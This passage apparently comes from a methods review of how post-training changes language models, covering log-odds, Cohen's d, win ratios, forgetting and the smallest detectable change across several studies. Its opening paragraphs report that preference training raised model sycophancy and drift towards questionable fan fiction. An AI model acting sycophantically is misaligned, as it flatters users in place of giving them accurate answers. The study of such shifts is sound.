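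Probably no one would have written a test for sycophancy about physics in advance, and a general sycophancy test would probably not have detected it. The model already scored high on standard sycophancy tests after SFT, and DPO changed its scores only slightly. DPO raised sycophancy much more in OLMo 3 7B, perhaps because the starting model or the tests were different.

Knowing which unwanted behaviours the data would teach did not make them easy to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning four of them. The best intervention for each reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. One of the four was writing fan fiction with questionable content, and the model still moved towards it after the researchers deleted the matching preference examples. When they extended the search to Olmo's SFT data, they found a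 much larger cluster of the same kind of story.

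## How large the changes are: units, noise and averages

Model diffing can find a change without measuring its size, and the studies that do measure size use different units. One reports log-odds, another a standardised difference, and a third a count of wins. Simple arithmetic can convert some of these units, but others leave out information needed for the conversion. Changes in opposite directions also cancel when researchers average them, and small changes are hard to tell from noise.

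### Odds, standard deviations and wins

In Bladon and Bent's geopolitical test, Qwen 2.5's score for favouring China rose from −0.15 to +2.91 log-odds. That is a rise of 3.06, so the odds grew by a factor of e^3.06, or about 21. The abstract gives an 18-fold shift in odds, which matches the final odds, e^2.91. The two figures are close only because Qwen's base model was nearly neutral. GLM 4 went from −1.47 to −0.10, so its odds of favouring China almost quadrupled, but its final odds are 0.9, which alone would look like a slight move against China.

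Qwen's two scores convert to probabilities of 46% and 95%, a rise of 49 percentage points. The same 3.06 increase in log-odds would take a model that already favoured China 95% of the time to 99.7%, a rise of only 5 points. The conversion also assumes that every scenario has the same log-odds. If half the scenarios scored +6 and the other half −0.18, the average would still be 2.91, but the average probability of choosing China would be 73% instead of 95%. Average log-odds therefore don't show how many answers would change.

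Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports a d of 0.11 for instruction tuning. This is an average over psychology experiments, with each experiment's d calculated from the prediction scores of the base and post-trained models. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen score from the base model is better than a randomly chosen one from the post-trained model about 53% of the time. Yet the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. Individual scores vary a lot because some human choices are hard for any model to predict, but averaging over many thousands of choices removes most of that variation.

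The same gap can also seem much larger when it is added up over many choices. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 nat, so a d of 0.11 is a gap of 0.11 nats per choice. The post-trained model then gives a typical human choice a probability about 10% lower than the base model does. The dataset has about 125 responses per participant, so the post-trained model makes a person's whole sequence of answers more than 900,000 times less probable than the base model does. If the standard deviation were 0.5 nats, the same gap would have a d of 0.22, so d alone doesn't show the size of the difference in nats.

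A count of wins doesn't show how large each win was. Shapira and colleagues report a win ratio of 9.7 to 1 in strategic games, based on 235 comparisons in which any difference in correlation counted as a win. They also report the median gap in correlation for three of the games.

| Game | Wins, base to post-trained | Median gap, models under 3 billion parameters | Median gap, 14 billion or more |
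|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 to 13 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The base models won 86% of the comparisons in the matrix games, although the typical gap there was small. A ratio is also unstable when one side has few wins. If five of the 235 comparisons had gone the other way, the overall ratio would have been 7.7 or 12.8 to 1, depending on which side gained them. The 235 are only about half of the 480 possible comparisons, because the researchers excluded pairs that put too little probability on the permitted moves and pairs in which neither model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.3. The direction of the result is more certain than the ratio, because the base models still won most comparisons at every threshold the researchers tried.

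The d of 0.11 for psychology experiments and the win ratio of 9.7 to 1 for games are different measures, so they don't show that post-training does more damage in games. Counting wins in the psychology data would also give a lopsided ratio. A fair comparison would need one measure for both, such as the average loss in nats per choice.

### Averages across models

In Cho and Koshiyama's test of optimism, the changes in the eleven matched pairs ranged from −16.2 to +53.5 points. At least three ways of averaging the results are reasonable, and each measures something different.

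| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the models become more optimistic? | Average of the changes, with their signs | +8.3 |
| How far did the models move? | Average of the changes, without their signs | 19.8 |
| Did the models end up further from neutral? | Average distance from zero after training, minus the distance before | +1.7 |

Optimism rose by an average of 8 points after post-training, but this is a poor summary because no family behaves like the overall average. The Qwen pairs fell by an average of 12 points and the Llama pairs rose by 25. The overall average also depends heavily on which models were available. It falls to +3.8 without Gemma and rises to +16 if each of the four families is given equal weight. The median is −2.8, the change for Mistral, whose base model rarely gave a readable answer.

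The third row shows that the models moved by about 20 points on average, but their typical distance from neutral rose only from 11.8 to 13.6. Post-training changed which way many of them leaned without making the group much more or less biased.

Random error never cancels out of an unsigned average. Even if post-training had no effect, the average measured change would be about 0.8 times the standard error. Cho and Koshiyama give margins of 2 to 3 points for a model's score, which would produce an average unsigned change of only 1 or 2 points. Noise therefore explains little of the 19.8, but it could explain most of an unsigned average of 2.

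Signed averages also depend on which direction counts as positive. Across Bladon and Bent's seven pairs, the average change towards China was only about +0.15 log-odds, because the Western and Chinese models mostly moved in opposite directions. If a move towards the developer's side counts as positive, the average is +1.16. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the models had barely changed.

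### Answers that change in both directions

Changes can cancel within a single model too. Suppose a base model gives biased answers to 9 out of 100 questions and its post-trained version does so for 11.

| | Biased after | Unbiased after |
|---|---|---|
| Biased before | 1 | 8 |
| Unbiased before | 10 | 81 |

Ten answers became biased and eight became unbiased, so the net change is 2 but the gross change is 18. Only one of the original nine biased answers is still biased after post-training. If the eight were about women and the ten about disabled people, the bias has mostly shifted from women to disabled people, and comparing 9% with 11% would not show this.

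Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues counted changes in knowledge and reasoning this way in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025; ICLR 2026). They studied nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of multiple-choice questions. They call the share of questions that go from right to wrong "forgetting" and the share that go from wrong to right "backward transfer". Backward transfer minus forgetting equals the ordinary change in accuracy.

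Some of these flips are only guesses. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random from k options, there are k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one. A model with accuracy a therefore gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result from the raw forgetting:

forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

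If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right, raw forgetting is 10%. Chance accounts for 2%, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6% for a fall of this size, which doesn't match its own formula. The correction for backward transfer is the same size, so correcting for chance normally reduces the gross change but not the net change.

The correction may be too small because it assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong after training. But if the model guesses again on a four-option question, it will be wrong three times out of four. Suppose a model answers the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly before and after training, and guesses at random on the other 40 both times. On average, 40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 answers will go from right to wrong without any forgetting. The formula removes only 3 of these and counts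 the other 4.5 as forgetting. Real models often repeat the same guess, which would reduce the number of changed answers, so the size of the error is uncertain.

A total can stay the same while its components change considerably, as they do in Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are percentages of questions, after the correction, for the base model and Meta's Instruct version.

| Questions | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Net |
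|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | +12.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | −9.8 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | −21.4 |

More than a fifth of the answers changed, but the total stayed almost the same. The "culture" result is less alarming than it sounds, because the category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues also prompted the base models differently, giving them worked examples and, on the general-knowledge test MMLU, having them answer without reasoning first. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from the difference in prompts.

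Across the four general Qwen 2.5 models, instruction tuning caused 6.7–8.5% forgetting and 8.2–11.0% backward transfer. Training base models to reason usually caused a similar amount of forgetting and larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. When developers gave an existing assistant more reasoning training, small datasets caused little forgetting, while forgetting with large ones ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%, and no single factor explained the range. Averaging the weights of the earlier and later models, a common remedy, did not reliably help. Harmon and colleagues point out that a "forgotten" answer may still be in the model. For example, some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't find them.

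In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of forgetting from knowledge to behaviour. They further trained released assistants on legal or medical material, so their results don't measure the step from base model to assistant. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a hard knowledge test rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, a loss that testing only knowledge would have missed.

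These percentages are relative, so they don't show the starting level. A fall of 16.4% is about 13 points for a model that began at 80 and about 3 points for one that began at 20. A decrease isn't always harmful. The same model became 4.3% less verbose, which some users would welcome, and Thede and colleagues accept that whether such a shift is harmful depends on how the model is used.

### The smallest change a study can detect

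The 18 changed answers in the example could be due to chance alone. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a biased answer each time it answers a question. If researchers run this model twice on the same 100 questions, about nine answers will change from unbiased to biased and about nine from biased to unbiased. A gross change therefore means little until researchers compare it with the number of answers that flip between two runs of the same model.

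Gross change also determines how precisely a study can measure net change. When the net change is small, its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of flips, which here is √18, or about 4.2 answers. A net change of 2 answers is well within one standard error. Researchers would need about 3,500 questions to have a good chance of detecting a net change of 2% when 18% of answers flip.

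By convention, a study has a good chance of detecting a change if it would do so 80% of the time. An estimate counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss it. The true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors for 80% of studies to detect it.

In Cho and Koshiyama's test, assistants' scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. Dividing this by the square root of 60, the number of scenarios, gives a standard error of 1.3 points for one model and, if the errors are independent, 1.8 points for the difference between two. The smallest change the test can reliably detect is about 5 points. Ten of the eleven changes are larger than this, although base models that often failed to answer have wider margins of error. Asking each question ten times reduces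 the error only a little, because the 60 scenarios stay the same.

A test with this much noise can also exaggerate small effects. Only estimates of at least 3.6 points would be significant, so if post-training really changed optimism by 2 points, a researcher who published only significant results would overstate the effect every time.

A test's precision depends on how many independent items it contains, which can be far fewer than the number of questions. Bladon and Bent's scenarios about border skirmishes resemble each other, so the researchers treat the 13 types of scenario as the independent units when they calculate margins of error. The margins are ±0.19 for Qwen's base model and ±0.85 for the post-trained one. The change of 3.06 therefore has a margin of roughly ±0.87, which means the odds grew between 9-fold and 51-fold. In a pair this noisy, they could reliably detect only changes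 of about 1.2 log-odds or more. Qwen's change is far larger than that, but a change the size of Baichuan's (+0.42) would usually go undetected.

The choice of prompt adds variation that these margins don't include. *SoundnessBench (2026)* tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with two prompts, a standard one and one they call aggressive. The aggressive prompt made both versions much more critical.

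| Prompt | Weak proposals identified: base / tuned | Sound proposals identified: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.0% / 19.2% | 92.5% / 92.8% |
| Aggressive | 98.7% / 89.3% | 3.4% / 17.2% |

Instruction tuning seems to have no effect with the standard prompt, but with the aggressive prompt the two versions differ by 9 points on one task and 14 on the other. Changing the prompt shifts either model's results by far more than the gap between the models, so a study that uses one prompt measures only one value from a wide range. Averaging each model's two percentages would shrink the gap under the aggressive prompt to about 2 points, because the tuned model is worse at one task and better at the other.

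Training is also partly random, and changing only the random seed can give an assistant the opposite cognitive bias, even with the same instruction data. Developers normally release one assistant per base model, which gives a sample of one training run. That is enough to test whether Qwen's released assistant favours China more than its base model does, because both models are fixed and more test questions can settle it. To test whether Alibaba's post-training method makes models favour China, we would also need to know how much the results vary when the method is run again, which a single run can't measure.

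Adding more questions does little to help with the second kind of claim. In the optimism test, the changes across the five Qwen pairs have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which reflects differences in model size and generation as well as chance. Suppose chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the choice of scenarios adds a standard error of 1.8 points.

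| Design | Smallest change reliably detected |
|---|---|
| One training run, 60 scenarios | 12 points |
| One training run, 600 scenarios | 11 points |
| Four training runs, 60 scenarios | 8 points |

Outside researchers can rarely repeat a developer's full post-training, but they can repeat smaller versions of it on open data. Testing models of several sizes from one family is a partial substitute for repeated runs, though these models share data and methods and may all have the same quirk.

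### What a report of effect size should state

Readers could compare studies much more easily if each one gave:

- both models' scores in the original unit, and which direction counts as positive;
- the probabilities behind any log-odds or ratio, including the total probability on the permitted answers;
- the number of answers that changed in each direction, next to the number that change when the same model takes the test twice;
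- signed and unsigned averages across models, with separate results for each family;
- the margin of error, and whether it covers test items, prompts, repeated answers or training runs;
- the result for every prompt tried;
- the share of answers or model pairs excluded, and why;
- the number of training runs, and whether the claim concerns a released model or a training method;
- the smallest change the study could reliably detect, especially if it reports no effect.
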